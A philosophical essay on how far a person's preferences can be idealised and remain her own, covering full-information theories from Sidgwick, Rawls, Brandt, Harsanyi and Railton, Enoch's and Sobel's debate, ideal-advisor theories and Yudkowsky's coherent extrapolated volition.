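# How far a person's preferences can be idealised and still be that person's own

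## What it means to idealise a preference

To idealise a preference is to replace what a person wants now with what she would want under better conditions, for instance with more information or clearer reasoning. Moral philosophers use this to define what is good for a person. Welfare economists use it to decide which of her choices should count when they measure how well off she is. The idea goes back at least to Victorian moral philosophy. Versions of it appear in twentieth-century theories of justice, in utilitarianism (the view that one should do whatever produces the most welfare overall), and in a 2004 proposal about what an artificial intelligence should aim at.

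People often want things because they are ignorant or confused, so it seems sensible to correct their preferences to some degree, but there is no obvious point at which to stop. A person who learns one missing fact is still recognisably herself. If she learned every fact, experienced from the inside every life she might lead and gained a far more powerful mind, she might want things that have little to do with the person she was at the start, and it is unclear at what point those preferences would stop being hers.

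### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), the essay that contains the proposal about artificial intelligence, also provides a useful first example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks a friend for that box, but the friend knows the diamond is in box B. The friend could hand over B, advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes, slip the diamond into A, or even let him choose wrongly so that he takes more care next time. It seems unhelpful to give Fred box A and consider the matter closed because he got what he asked for.

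Yudkowsky explains why in four ways. Fred would be disappointed with A and happier with B. He would later regret choosing A but would not regret choosing B. He wanted the box with the diamond, and A mattered to him only because he wrongly guessed that the diamond was in it. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B.

All of these reasons point to the same box for Fred, but they can diverge if the story changes slightly. Suppose box A holds a glass copy so good that Fred will never find out. He will be as happy with A as with B and will regret nothing, yet he still will not have the diamond. The economist John Harsanyi made a similar point in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* against theories that equate a person's utility with her happiness. He argued that people want real success or love, and do not want the illusion of them even where they could not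 tell the difference. That leaves two reasons, which are what Fred wanted under the right description and what he would have chosen with the facts. Now suppose Fred also learns that men died digging the stone out, and this puts him off diamonds altogether. He still wanted the box with the diamond in it, which is B, but if he had known the facts he would have chosen neither box. Redescribing Fred's want and informing Fred are different operations, and they agree only as long as the new information does not change the want itself.

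A person's actual preferences are what she wants now, with her present beliefs and reasoning. Idealisation replaces them with the preferences she would have under improved conditions. The person she would be under those conditions is her idealised self, and extrapolation means working out what that self would want. Yudkowsky calls the result her "volition", as distinct from her "decision", so Fred decides on A although his volition is for B. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by crazy88 and a co-author, distinguishes an idealised agent, who has certain perfections such as knowing every logical truth, from an extrapolated agent, who is whatever the original agent would become after a definite change or experience. An extrapolated agent in this strict sense need not be ideal, though the essay later calls both kinds "idealized" for convenience.

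Nobody can observe an idealised self, so someone has to construct its preferences. In Harsanyi's paper, a patient named Ron has severe pneumonia and asks for medicine B, when only medicine A would work on the type he has. His actual preference for B shows in what he says and does, while his informed preference for A is what Harsanyi calls a "theoretical construct". For Ron and Fred, the construction is so short that people skip over it and simply say that Ron wants A or that Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky warns that calling a procedure "volition-extrapolating" doesn't guarantee that it finds what a person would want. One could give that name to a process that imagines a potted plant in Fred's place and infers his wishes from its leaves.

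He then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and asks him a much harder question: what should the code of a benevolent AI look like? To answer, Fred would need years of education, new skills, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps a better mind. The different people he could become would probably write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of those people as himself. Even so, his present wishes can settle parts of a question he is very far from understanding. He does not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want a machine to cover the solar system in them.

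Yudkowsky measures this by "distance", which is roughly how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated want to the person as he is now. At short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained the want. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it became obvious in retrospect. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

### The classic formulas

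Philosophers had been defining the improved conditions for well over a century before Fred's case. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick reached his definition by revising Hobbes's simpler view that a man calls good whatever he desires. A man may want champagne that he knows will disagree with him, and even a desire with no bad consequences may disappoint him once he satisfies it. What he desires is therefore only his apparent good. Sidgwick then considers whether a man's real good is whatever he would not afterwards regret. He rejects this too, because some conduct changes people's desires for the worse, and a man may live out "the life of a contented pig" without regret when he might have been something better. This counts against one of the explanations of Fred's case, since a person may feel no regret only because his desires have been so badly damaged.

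Sidgwick defines a man's future good on the whole as what he would now desire and seek if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of all the courses open to him and adequately realised them in imagination. Because the test is what he would desire now, it does not count desires he might acquire later, such as those he would have if he became a pig.

Sidgwick considered it intelligible and admissible to define a person's good as what she would desire if she were fully informed. This definition rests entirely on facts, actual or hypothetical, about her desires, and includes no dictate of reason. He preferred to define her good as what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason, which he thought closer to common sense. The two definitions differ when a fully informed person still wants something foolish. Under the first, the foolish thing is good for her, while under the second,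 her wanting it may show that her desires are out of harmony with reason.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, adopted the fact-based version and applied it to whole plans of life. A person's rational plan is the one she would choose after careful reflection if she knew every relevant fact, imagined living out each plan open to her, and found the one that would best fulfil her more fundamental desires. Rawls assumes that she makes no errors of reasoning and has no misconceptions about what she really wants. He does not advise anyone to try to reach that position, since deliberation takes time and effort, and a person who settles for a satisfactory plan can be perfectly rational. If she does the best she can with what she knows, her plan is "subjectively" rational, and she is not to blame for any gap between her apparent good and her real good. The plan she would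 choose with full information is a standard for her real good, whether or not she ever works it out.

According to Loeb (1995), Richard Brandt counts as rational all and only the desires that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning roughly the fullest criticism and correction by facts and logic. Brandt had in mind therapies that confront a patient with facts about the things she is drawn to. Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt requires knowledge only of established facts, while Sidgwick, and later Peter Railton, appeal to perfect or full information. Railton asks what a person's informed self would want her uninformed self to want. In 1700, a patient's desire to be bled by her doctor might have passed Brandt's test, since the facts against bleeding were not yet established, but it would presumably have failed Sidgwick's.

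Brandt's test also reveals an ambiguity that affects the other formulas. Adrian Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, distinguishes two readings of it. On the "democratic" reading, surviving the treatment makes a desire rational, whatever the reason it survived. On the "elite" reading, the treatment is only a way of detecting which desires are rational. She models these on two readings of the claim that experienced judges pick out the higher pleasures: either their choosing a pleasure makes it higher, or their experience lets them recognise that it already was. On the democratic reading, a phobia that no facts could remove would count as rational. On the elite reading it need not, but then something other than the treatment must make a desire rational.

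Harsanyi sets out his version in an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). His principle of preference autonomy holds that, in deciding what is good or bad for an individual, the ultimate criterion can only be that individual's own wants. Yet people plainly want things that are bad for them. Harsanyi therefore separates manifest preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion, from "true" preferences, which a person would have if she had all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. He insists that the final criterion is still her own preferences, used "in some suitable way", and most disputes about idealisation could be understood as disputes about which ways are suitable.

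Harsanyi's later paper defines informed preferences by information and full use of it, dropping the clause about a suitable state of mind. It then adds a separate requirement that the preferences be genuine, which excludes a compulsive hand-washer's preference for washing again and a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. So even Harsanyi seems to have doubted that facts and logic would eliminate every such preference. In his essay in Sen and Williams, he allows that sadism or envy may be among a person's true preferences, and he excludes them from social utility in a further step, on moral grounds. Idealising preferences is therefore separate from moralising them, since a malicious man with perfect information may remain malicious and become more effective.

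None of these definitions lists greater intelligence among the improvements, though one may doubt that an ordinary person could take in all the information Sidgwick requires. Their purpose also differs from Yudkowsky's. According to crazy88 and the co-author, philosophers who offer such theories are typically defining what it means for something to be good for a person, so the definition has to give a plausible answer in every case. A procedure for finding out what is good for her only has to be reasonably accurate. If an idealised self very different from the actual person gave an absurd verdict, that would refute a definition, but someone who only wanted guidance could take it as a sign that they had idealised too far.

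### Three ways of moving away from an actual want

All the formulas involve improving the person, which can mean several different things. She may gain facts, such as the one missed by the man in crazy88's essay who reaches for a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. She may reason better, like the person Yudkowsky imagines who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see a simpler way and prefer it after another week's thought. She may gain experience, or the imagined equivalent that Sidgwick and Rawls ask for. Or she may become cleverer. Yudkowsky openly stretches his phrase "thought faster" to cover a mind with more neurons, so the phrase includes both an extra week of thinking and a larger brain, which are very different changes.

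The want we attribute to a person can also change without any change in the person, if we describe it at a different level of generality, meaning more or less abstractly. Fred's want could be described as a want for box A, for the box with the diamond, for a diamond, or for something precious. Going from "box A" to "the box with the diamond" looks like ordinary understanding. But a friend who gave Fred a sapphire because he "really" wanted something precious would have made a mistake, and no fact about the world that Fred was missing would explain what the mistake was.

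Some accounts also move from one person's preferences to those of many. Harsanyi defines social utility in terms of everybody's true preferences, and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would involve finding agreement among the extrapolated wants of humankind. Combining preferences doesn't require changing anyone's. A village could add up its inhabitants' preferences just as they are and reach a decision that one of them hates.

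How far a preference can be idealised depends on three separate limits: how much the person may learn and change, how abstractly the preference may be described, and how many other people may be involved. Setting one of these limits does not set the others.

An invented example helps to distinguish them. Ana is devout. She plays the organ in her village church and wants to live near her sister, who has a farm in the same valley. She is about to apply for an office job in the city because she has heard that the parish will stop paying its organist.

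Stage 1 corrects one factual mistake by telling Ana that the parish has just renewed the post. She would at once want to stay. This is the same kind of correction as in the case of Fred and the boxes. Stage 2 removes errors of reasoning. Ana has concluded that she cannot both keep the post and live near her sister, but she has never compared the hours of the services with the times of the valley bus, though she knows both. Once she does, she sees that she can keep the post and live near her sister. It is hard to imagine her objecting to either correction.

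At stage 3 Ana gains vivid knowledge of every life open to her, including many lives without religion, and she loses her faith. The playing now means something else to her, or nothing. Sidgwick's and Rawls's accounts seem to lead directly to this result, since both require her to know what all the alternatives would be like. Harsanyi's leads there if the feel of an unbeliever's life counts as a relevant fact, and Brandt's if her devotion would not survive the treatment. She might lose her faith because she discovers a mistake in her reasons for believing, or because knowing so many other lives wears the belief away, and "full information" covers both. Yudkowsky's scale does not quite fit her case, because today's Ana could understand what her stage 3 self recommends and still be appalled by it.

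In Stage 4, Ana becomes so much more intelligent that she can no longer explain her advice to today's Ana, which makes the distance between them "long" in Yudkowsky's sense. Today's Ana could only take the advice on trust, from someone who has little in common with her except their shared past.

Ana's preference can be taken just as far from its original form without idealising it, by describing it more generally. She wants to play this organ in this church. Somebody could restate that as wanting to make sacred music, to make music, or to have a rewarding activity, and each restatement is true of her today, before she learns anything about the parish accounts. A helper who refuses to go past stage 1 might therefore still find her a rewarding activity in a garden centre two hundred miles from her sister. Another might go all the way to stage 4 and leave her playing the same organ, for reasons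 that neither the helper nor today's Ana could understand.

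## Why idealise at all, and how much each reason allows

Once Ana learns that the parish has renewed her post, nobody would keep urging her towards the office job. This is surprisingly hard to explain on subjectivism about well-being, the view that a person's attitudes make things good for her rather than detect a good that was already there. On this view, playing the organ is good for Ana because she has the right kind of favourable attitude to it. Rawls, Brandt and Harsanyi all offer subjectivist formulas, but these formulas all rely on attitudes that Ana does not actually have.

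In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argues that subjectivists have no good reason to idealise a person's preferences. Other philosophers had made similar complaints, but in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel treats Enoch's as the most fully developed and defends subjectivism against it. If Enoch is right, the awkward result for subjectivists is that they should not idealise at all.

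### Enoch's watch

Enoch starts from a case where idealising plainly makes sense. Someone who wants to know the time should charge her watch's batteries and perhaps have the mechanism cleaned. This helps because the time does not depend on what the watch shows, and a watch in good order shows the time more reliably.

Now suppose that whatever the watch showed was the time simply because the watch showed it. Charging the batteries would then not make it more accurate, since it would still be right as it ran down.

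Subjectivists think desires are like this second watch. They hold that a person's desires settle what is good for her, so they cannot say that better conditions make her desires more reliable, because there is no independent good that her desires could reflect accurately or inaccurately. A subjectivist who says this is treating informed desire as evidence of a good that exists anyway, which abandons subjectivism.

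Enoch then considers another obvious reason to idealise, which is that it gives a theory better verdicts. In Sobel's example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be doomed. A theory based on her actual desires would count the marriage as good for her. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that idealised theories avoid such mistakes, but he thinks this is not enough to justify idealising. One could in principle construct any number of theories that give the right verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour. A condition added only to correct a theory's verdicts is ad hoc.

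The philosopher David Lewis suggested another reason, which is that idealisation copies what people already do. When they are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust the desire that results. Enoch accepts this, but explains it by saying that ordinary people are realists about value, perhaps without noticing, and believe that fuller imagination helps them see what is really good. If so, they imagine things more fully for the same reason that people keep a watch in working order, which is to track something that doesn't depend on it.

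The argument also needs the premise that subjectivists should start from actual desires, so that the burden of justification falls on those who idealise. Enoch defends this premise by arguing that the concerns that attract people to subjectivism are about actual people. Bernard Williams wanted a person's reasons to be capable of explaining what she does, and Railton wanted a person's good to suit or engage her. Enoch thinks both concerns are about the person as she actually is. He also suspects that no one would have idealised if relying on actual desires had led to acceptable conclusions.

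Subjectivists therefore face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to go by actual desires, but the resulting theory is hopeless. Going by idealised desires gives a better theory, but subjectivists have no reason they can accept for idealising. Enoch allows that a subjectivist could escape by admitting that ordinary thought about value is confused and offering idealised desire as a replacement that keeps whatever it can of ordinary thought. He concedes that his arguments do not damage this kind of theory. This is a large concession because, as Sobel points out, Brandt, Railton, Williams and Lewis all offered their theories in that spirit.

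The charge of patching fits some of the history. Sidgwick moved away from Hobbes's definition because of cases like the man who wants champagne that will disagree with him, and Harsanyi added a separate requirement to exclude the preferences of the compulsive hand-washer. Sobel replies that anyone rigging a theory to give the answers they already believed would be unlikely to choose a full-information account, since a standard complaint about such accounts is that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want. This is only partly convincing. A philosopher can add conditions until the familiar cases come out right without knowing what the theory implies about unfamiliar ones, and that may be roughly what happened.

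### Wanting the option as it really is

Sobel's main reply is that Enoch has overlooked the best reason for idealising, which Sobel thinks most people in the debate had assumed all along. A person who forms a desire while misinformed about an option wants the option as she falsely imagines it. If she understood what living with the option would be like, her desire would respond to the option as it really is. The information is meant to give her what Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual".

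To show that this needs no independent standard of value, Sobel describes a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste does not spoil whichever flavour comes first. They can do all this double-blind, with nobody aiming at a particular answer. The test has to get the facts right about how each flavour tastes to her, but not about which flavour is good or which she ought to prefer, because her own liking settles that.

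In the ice cream test, idealising helps a person understand the options better. A subjectivist can accept that there are facts about the options without accepting that there are independent facts about her good. Enoch misses this in his watch comparison because he assumes that the only thing idealising could help her understand better is what is good.

Sobel claims that a misinformed person's desire is less genuinely for the thing she says she wants, in the sense people have in mind when they say afterwards that they "didn't really want" something. He admits that it is still sensible to say she wants it. He adds that a theory that gave authority to desires that fit their objects worse would look far more ad hoc than one that preferred those that fit better.

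This explains well why a misinformed desire should lose its authority, but less well why a desire the person has never had should take its place. Sobel also wants to say that pineapple would be good for someone who has never tasted it, has no wish to, and would love it. Her case involves no misinformed desire. She would want pineapple if she knew what it was like, but Sobel needs a further argument to connect that fact with the person as she is.

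Sobel finds one in his attack on Enoch's starting point. Railton worried that an account of someone's good might be intolerably alienating to her, but Sobel denies that only actual desires can avoid this. Someone who would like butter pecan ice cream if she tried it has no reason to feel that it is foreign to her. Visitors to a town ask local people which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because the resulting desires might be alien. If subjectivists had to begin from every actual desire, they would also have to include desires that a person disowns, such as an addict's craving, which she may find more alien than anything she would want if she knew more.

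That seems right about ice cream and restaurants. But Sobel claims that people are "typically" not alienated from the desires they would have with more information, and in his examples the person learns about a dish and otherwise stays much the same. Enoch does not accept Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, which opens by noting again that theories which build value out of our responses rarely count all our actual responses, and privilege some of them.

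### Other reasons to idealise

In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Antti Kauppinen objects that Sobel's reply at best justifies one part of a theory of what is good for a person, and could not be extended to moral or aesthetic value. Kauppinen starts instead from the trouble people get into when they act on whatever they happen to feel, such as ill health, garish wallpaper or a broken marriage, which they themselves consider bad. To avoid such outcomes, they learn to discount some of their responses and defer to others. For problems about a person's own interests, this means gathering information, thinking about how an action will affect her later desires, and making her attitudes more coherent. For Kauppinen, the ideal standpoint is the one whose adoption most reliably avoids the trouble.

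This also gives a different explanation of the practice Lewis described, one that does not require an independent order of values. People trust desires that come from full imagination because desires for things they know poorly lead to choices that do not satisfy for long.

In *Idealization and the Heart of Subjectivism*, Dale Dorsey argues that both sides have missed that idealisation can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. He thinks the central idea of subjectivism does require idealised attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. His account of valuing suggests what a different role might be. On that account, as Kelley (2021) states it in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, what a person values depends on what she would judge, under proper conditions, to be good for her in itself and not merely as a means.

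Idealisation is usually thought to correct values Ana already has. But if what she values is itself a matter of what she would believe under proper conditions, idealisation comes in earlier, in working out what her values are. It may be easier to defend there, because a subjectivist needs to know what Ana values and cannot rely on what she says when she is tired or muddled. The reason to idealise then comes from the theory's own subject matter. Much depends on which conditions are proper. If they include knowing first-hand what it is like to be an unbeliever, it could turn out that Ana does not value her religious life today, even as she kneels in church. That is a strange thing to say about her, and it suggests that the conditions for finding out what someone values have to be fairly modest.

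Sobel mentions one more reason to idealise, which he then sets aside. The role of reason is to discover what is true, and desires cannot be true or false, so the most rational desires a person can have are those she forms with complete and accurate information. Giving authority to what she would want if she were more rational does not seem arbitrary. But Sobel doubts that most subjectivists had this reason in mind, because neither Williams nor Lewis asked that a person know everything. Williams asked only that she have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that she imagine her options with complete accuracy.

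### How far these reasons take Ana

All of these reasons support stage 1, where Ana learns that the parish has renewed her post, though this stage hardly needs idealisation. Donald Hubin, whom Sobel discusses, gives authority to what a person actually wants for its own sake and to whatever really leads to it. Ana wants the office job only as a way to earn a living, and she wants it because of a false rumour. Hubin could therefore advise her to stay without appealing to any desire that she does not already have. The office job would be good for her only on the view that Enoch treats as the natural one for a subjectivist, on which every actual desire counts, whatever it rests on.

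At stage 2 Ana compares the service times with the bus times and sees that she can keep the post and live near her sister. Williams's ban on false belief and Kauppinen's concern with people who fail to get what they want both allow this step. Sobel's reason also allows it if a picture of life in the valley that leaves out the bus counts as inaccurate.

A person's preferences can be incoherent even when she understands her options. Suppose that Ana understands three jobs perfectly well, but prefers the organ to the office, the office to the garden centre and the garden centre to the organ. Better forecasts would not help her. Kauppinen's argument gives her a reason to change, since someone who prefers in a circle can keep swapping jobs and never settle, but it does not determine which preference she should change. Reversing any one of the three would make her coherent, and each reversal puts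 a different job first. The office comes first if she reverses her preference between organ and office, the garden centre if she reverses the one between office and garden centre, and the organ if she reverses the one between garden centre and organ.

At stage 3, Ana knows vividly what every life open to her would be like, and she loses her faith. Sobel's reason for idealising seems to support going some way towards this. To compare the organist's life with the unbeliever's, she needs an accurate forecast of both, and to rank every life open to her, she needs a forecast of each. She needs only the truths that bear on what those lives would be like.

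But the ice cream test also shows how a procedure can distort preferences. The testers cleanse the taster's palate because a lingering flavour would give her a false impression of the next one. If they made her try ten thousand flavours in a row and she lost her liking for vanilla, they would blame the test. Ana may lose her faith in a similar way, because so many other lives have worn it down and not because she has discovered that she was wrong about the religious life. In that case her new preferences are partly a product of the procedure, and the wish for an accurate forecast does not support them. Sobel says that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it cannot guarantee such a forecast. He had himself doubted, as Connie Rosati did, whether anyone could have an accurate forecast of every possible life.

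It is different if Ana's faith is mistaken. She wants to play for God, and if there is no God, her playing is not what she takes it to be. Correcting that belief is the same kind of correction as telling her about the parish accounts, and even Williams's modest requirement would demand it. So a rule that permits only the correction of false beliefs could still change the belief she has built her life around. How much the rule changes her depends on which of her beliefs are false, and it makes no exception for the important ones.

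The argument from rationality reaches all of stage 3 because, on that argument, every additional truth is an improvement. But Sobel set this argument aside, and Hallvard Lillehammer, another critic of subjectivism, complains that it relies on normative notions that subjectivists had hoped to do without. Kauppinen's position is harder to place. He describes the standpoint of a person's own interests as the result of taking information and coherence "to the limit", which suggests that he would allow a lot of idealisation. Yet his reason for idealising at all was that people get into trouble by their own lights. Today's Ana would be appalled by advice to give up church, and following it would look to her like the sort of trouble she wanted to avoid. He could answer that her idealised self is only an adviser and that no actual person has to lose her faith, but Ana would still have to live with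 the advice.

These reasons support stage 4, where Ana becomes far more intelligent, only indirectly, because she might need a larger mind to hold all those forecasts at once. But with a larger mind she would probably also enjoy different things, so her liking a life would be poor evidence of what that life would be like for Ana as she is now. Similarly, if the ice cream testers gave their subject a dog's sense of smell, she would notice much more about each flavour, but they would no longer be finding out which one she likes with her own sense of smell.

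The reason that best supports stage 4 is the one that Enoch says subjectivists have to give up. If there were an independent fact about what is good for Ana, a more powerful mind might well be better at finding it, as a better watch is better at telling the time. No amount of intelligence would then be too much, provided that it kept making her more reliable. Crazy88 and the co-author distinguished using an idealised self to find out what is good for a person from using it to define what is good for them. Someone who does only the first can also appeal to this reason. They can improve the idealised Ana without facing Enoch's objection, because they are using her to track whatever makes a life good for Ana. But they can't assume that the improved Ana's wants are authoritative because they are hers.

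### Whether the reason for idealising fixes the limit

The purpose of idealising helps to show how far to go, though it need not tell us exactly where to stop. If we want an accurate forecast, for example, we have some reason to stop once the forecast is accurate. The purpose also shows when a step is a mistake, as with the ten thousand flavours, and Sobel relies on it when he says that the wish for accuracy can guide a choice between different idealisations.

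Some reasons for idealising, though, require a gap between what a person wants and what is good for her but don't determine how wide it should be. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith says one key aim of idealising is to allow that a person could be wrong about what she should value. Idealising could meet that aim by correcting just one of her false beliefs or all of them.

Even a precise reason for idealising can leave open how far to idealise. Imagine two idealised Anas with equally accurate pictures of life in the valley and the city. One has thought about the choice for a weekend and the other for ten years, and they choose differently. The picture was accurate enough after the weekend, so Sobel's reason neither requires the ten years nor rules them out.

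Enoch's starting point is that actual desires come first and every step away from them needs a justification. Anyone who accepts this should listen to the Ana of the weekend, because there is no reason for the ten years. Sobel rejects this starting point, as he must, because it is half of Enoch's case against him. But once he has rejected it, the lack of a reason for the ten years no longer counts against them. His reply therefore gives subjectivists a purpose for idealising, which could have set a limit, but it also removes the presumption that would have made them stop once they had achieved that purpose.

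They could use verdicts about cases to decide how far to idealise. Enoch himself says that if subjectivism did not favour actual desires, better verdicts would be reason enough to idealise. The limit would then depend on our intuitions about cases, which are weakest for idealised selves very unlike anyone we have met. Or they could return to Railton's worry about alienation and require that the idealised self's wants not be too foreign to the person. This looks more promising to me, although "suits her" is a loose phrase, and someone who thinks that music is objectively good for musical people can also say that it suits Ana. It would also be a separate constraint, since it does not follow from the wish for accurate information. Rosati's "two-tier" theory includes a constraint of this sort. It counts only the desires a person would have under conditions that she herself finds authoritative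 when sober and aware.

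## Whether a fully informed self can still speak for the person

Railton tries to meet the worry about alienation by asking the idealised self a different question. On simpler theories, what is good for Ana is whatever she would want for herself if she were fully informed. Railton instead asks what her fully informed self would want the actual Ana to want. This makes the idealised self an adviser, and Connie Rosati later called the whole family of theories, including those of Sidgwick, Rawls and Brandt, "Ideal Advisor" theories.

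### Railton's adviser

In an essay of 1986, reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), Railton starts from what a person wants now. He compares wanting something to finding sugar sweet, since both responses depend on how the person is made and on the circumstances. Such wants often come from ignorance or confusion, so they cannot settle what is good for the person. Railton therefore imagines A+, an idealised version of an actual person, A. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, makes no mistakes about means to ends, and knows everything about A's body, mind, history and situation. We ask A+ what he would want A to want if he were to find himself in A's actual condition.

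A+, the fully informed version of A, uses facts about A to work out what he would want A to want. Railton holds that these facts, rather than A+'s wants, make it true that something is in A's interest. Something is good for A if it would satisfy an interest of this kind.

Railton's example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad and feels miserable. Lonnie craves a glass of milk because it is familiar and he hopes it will settle his stomach. But he is dehydrated, which travellers often cannot tell from how they feel, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, how quickly they would help, and that they would ease his homesickness. So Lonnie-Plus might well want Lonnie to want clear liquids, although Lonnie-Plus need not be thirsty himself.

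Asking what a fully informed self would want for the actual person, rather than for itself, solves some problems that defeat the simpler theories. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by crazy88 and a co-author, describes someone who wants to see a film and would do well to look up the times. Her fully informed self already knows the times and has no wish to look them up, but she could still want her actual self to do so. In *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. It would be odd to conclude that a difficult theorem is good for the labourer. As an adviser, the informed self can love mathematics and still recommend something else to the labourer.

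Railton also wants experience to be able to bear out the advice. Tad, another traveller in the same state, happens to want clear liquids, drinks them and perks up while Lonnie stays listless. The milk makes Lonnie feel worse, but he feels better after drinking some 7-Up, which he bought because the sign looked familiar. After several such trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill. He never receives ideal information, but trial and error bring his wants closer to what Lonnie-Plus would have advised. Railton admits that this mechanism is unreliable, and that people can live out normal lives without recognising some of their most basic interests.

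Lonnie is an easy case, though, because he and Lonnie-Plus both want him to feel better and disagree only about the means. How he feels the next morning will show who was right, and a pharmacist would have given him the same advice as Lonnie-Plus. At stage 3, where Ana has lost her faith through vivid knowledge of other lives, she and her adviser may disagree about whether she should be in church at all, and it is hard to think of anything that would settle that disagreement so quickly.

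### Whether the adviser is on her side

An adviser's wants are a poor guide to a person's good unless the adviser wishes that person well. Railton does not say what makes A+, the fully informed self, wish A, the actual person, well. Shemmer compares A+ with John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John's want is about what his neighbour should do, but he has it for his own benefit. An idealised self might similarly want leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self.

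Shemmer objects that the obvious reply, requiring the adviser to care about the actual person, makes the definition circular. On Shemmer's view, caring about someone in the relevant sense means wanting what is good for her, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

Railton's wording offers a way round this. His adviser considers what to want in case he finds himself in A's position, so he seems to need only the ordinary concern people have for themselves. But people do not always plan kindly for what they might become. A convinced atheist may ask her friends to talk her out of religion if she ever converts, and may mean it even if religion would make her happy.

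Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that defining a person's well-being by her fully informed preferences is unworkable. Crazy88 and the co-author discuss four of his objections. The last is that the idealised self might think her actual self better off dead. We might judge our own life harshly after an accident that severely damaged our minds, and an idealised self might judge any ordinary life the same way. Her verdict would then reflect the contrast with her own condition rather than how good or bad the ordinary life is.

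Yudkowsky, in a comment on the essay, suggests that this objection depends on a quirk of human judgement. People assess gains and losses against their current situation, and a loss typically hurts two or two and a half times as much as an equal gain pleases. Judging this way can lead to circular preferences, so he thinks anyone extrapolating a person's wants would have to remove the quirk anyway. The adviser could then judge Ana's life without comparing it to the adviser's own, while still predicting accurately how Ana would feel.

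That could well cure an adviser's contempt if it comes from the contrast with the actual person, but the adviser might also dislike her for what she is. Another commenter worries that advisers would recommend whatever life made the person most like the advisers, or would decide that she was not really them and make her life as amusing as possible.

Shemmer looks for a standard other than benevolence, requiring that the adviser have good reasons for her advice and respect the person's autonomy. He then tries several readings of Railton's question. Suppose a man is about to drink bitter lemonade, which he dislikes, thinking it is gin. If his adviser wants him to stop wanting the drink immediately, without learning anything new, the change would make no sense to him. If she imagines him with all of her information, he becomes a copy of her, and what suits him is no longer distinct from what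 suits her. If she imagines that he has learned only what she wants for him, she still has no standard for deciding what to want for him.

Shemmer settles on an amended version, in which the adviser may want the person to have a desire only if it would be rational for him to adopt it on learning that she wanted him to. For that to be rational, he or someone he could reasonably trust must be able to see the justification. This version gives the right result for a man who mistakes petrol for gin, since evidence could convince him and he already wants to live. It works badly for a man who is in the mood for an action film, goes to the new Bond film and hates it, when he would have loved a drama. The Bond film was a perfectly good action film, so on Shemmer's view no information he could have had beforehand would have justified a change of mind, and his adviser could not reasonably want him to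 choose the drama. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either the theory or the intuition that the drama would have been better for the man.

Shemmer may be too strict about what could justify the change. A friend who has correctly predicted the man's reactions to fifty films surely gives him a reason to trust the next prediction. Shemmer would answer that the friend has predicted only what the man would come to like, which has no bearing on what he should want now unless it serves something he already wants. Most people who ask a friend about films seem to think such a prediction matters even if it serves nothing they already want.

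### One adviser for many characters

All of this assumes that there could be a fully informed adviser. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, denies that there could be one. She begins with choices, such as between a secular and a religious life, where each path would turn the chooser into a different person with different loves and hates.

1. How a person takes in information about a life depends on her character, including what she is able to feel.
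2. The lives open to one person call for different characters, and some of these exclude each other.
3. The adviser must fully appreciate all of these lives and then prefer one of them.

An adviser can appreciate all of the lives only if she has no definite character, but then she has no point of view from which to prefer any of them.

Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, explains why choosing between two ways of living differs from choosing between two flavours of ice cream. Eating licorice ice cream doesn't give anyone new tastes. But a person who could either become more attentive to other people's feelings or settle into "resolute obtuseness" has to decide which of her sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own.

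Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, shows how hard it is to let the adviser simply keep the character of the person she advises. Dave is lonely and has never thought of getting a cat, which would make him much happier, so he seems to lack information. Someone else knows all about opera but would want to go only if he had experienced it. A third person is too shy to enjoy being a comedian, but would find it immensely rewarding if he overcame his shyness. We are inclined to say that each person is making a mistake, and that in the last case his character is the source of it. But we can't say which traits an adviser ought to have without already knowing what makes a life go well. The only neutral course is to have her consider everything from the standpoint of every character the person could develop, and Rosati thinks such an adviser is impossible.

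Norlin is not convinced that Rosati has proved this, and thinks she shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems. He adds that her arguments do not apply to theories with weaker requirements, such as one on which the adviser knows everything the person is capable of knowing. Anton Tupa rejects the first premise. He argues in a doctoral thesis, which Gwern summarises in the LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*, that an adviser could assess a life from true statements about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. This may be right, but Railton asked for vivid knowledge and Sidgwick for an emotional forecast because they thought true statements alone often leave people unmoved.

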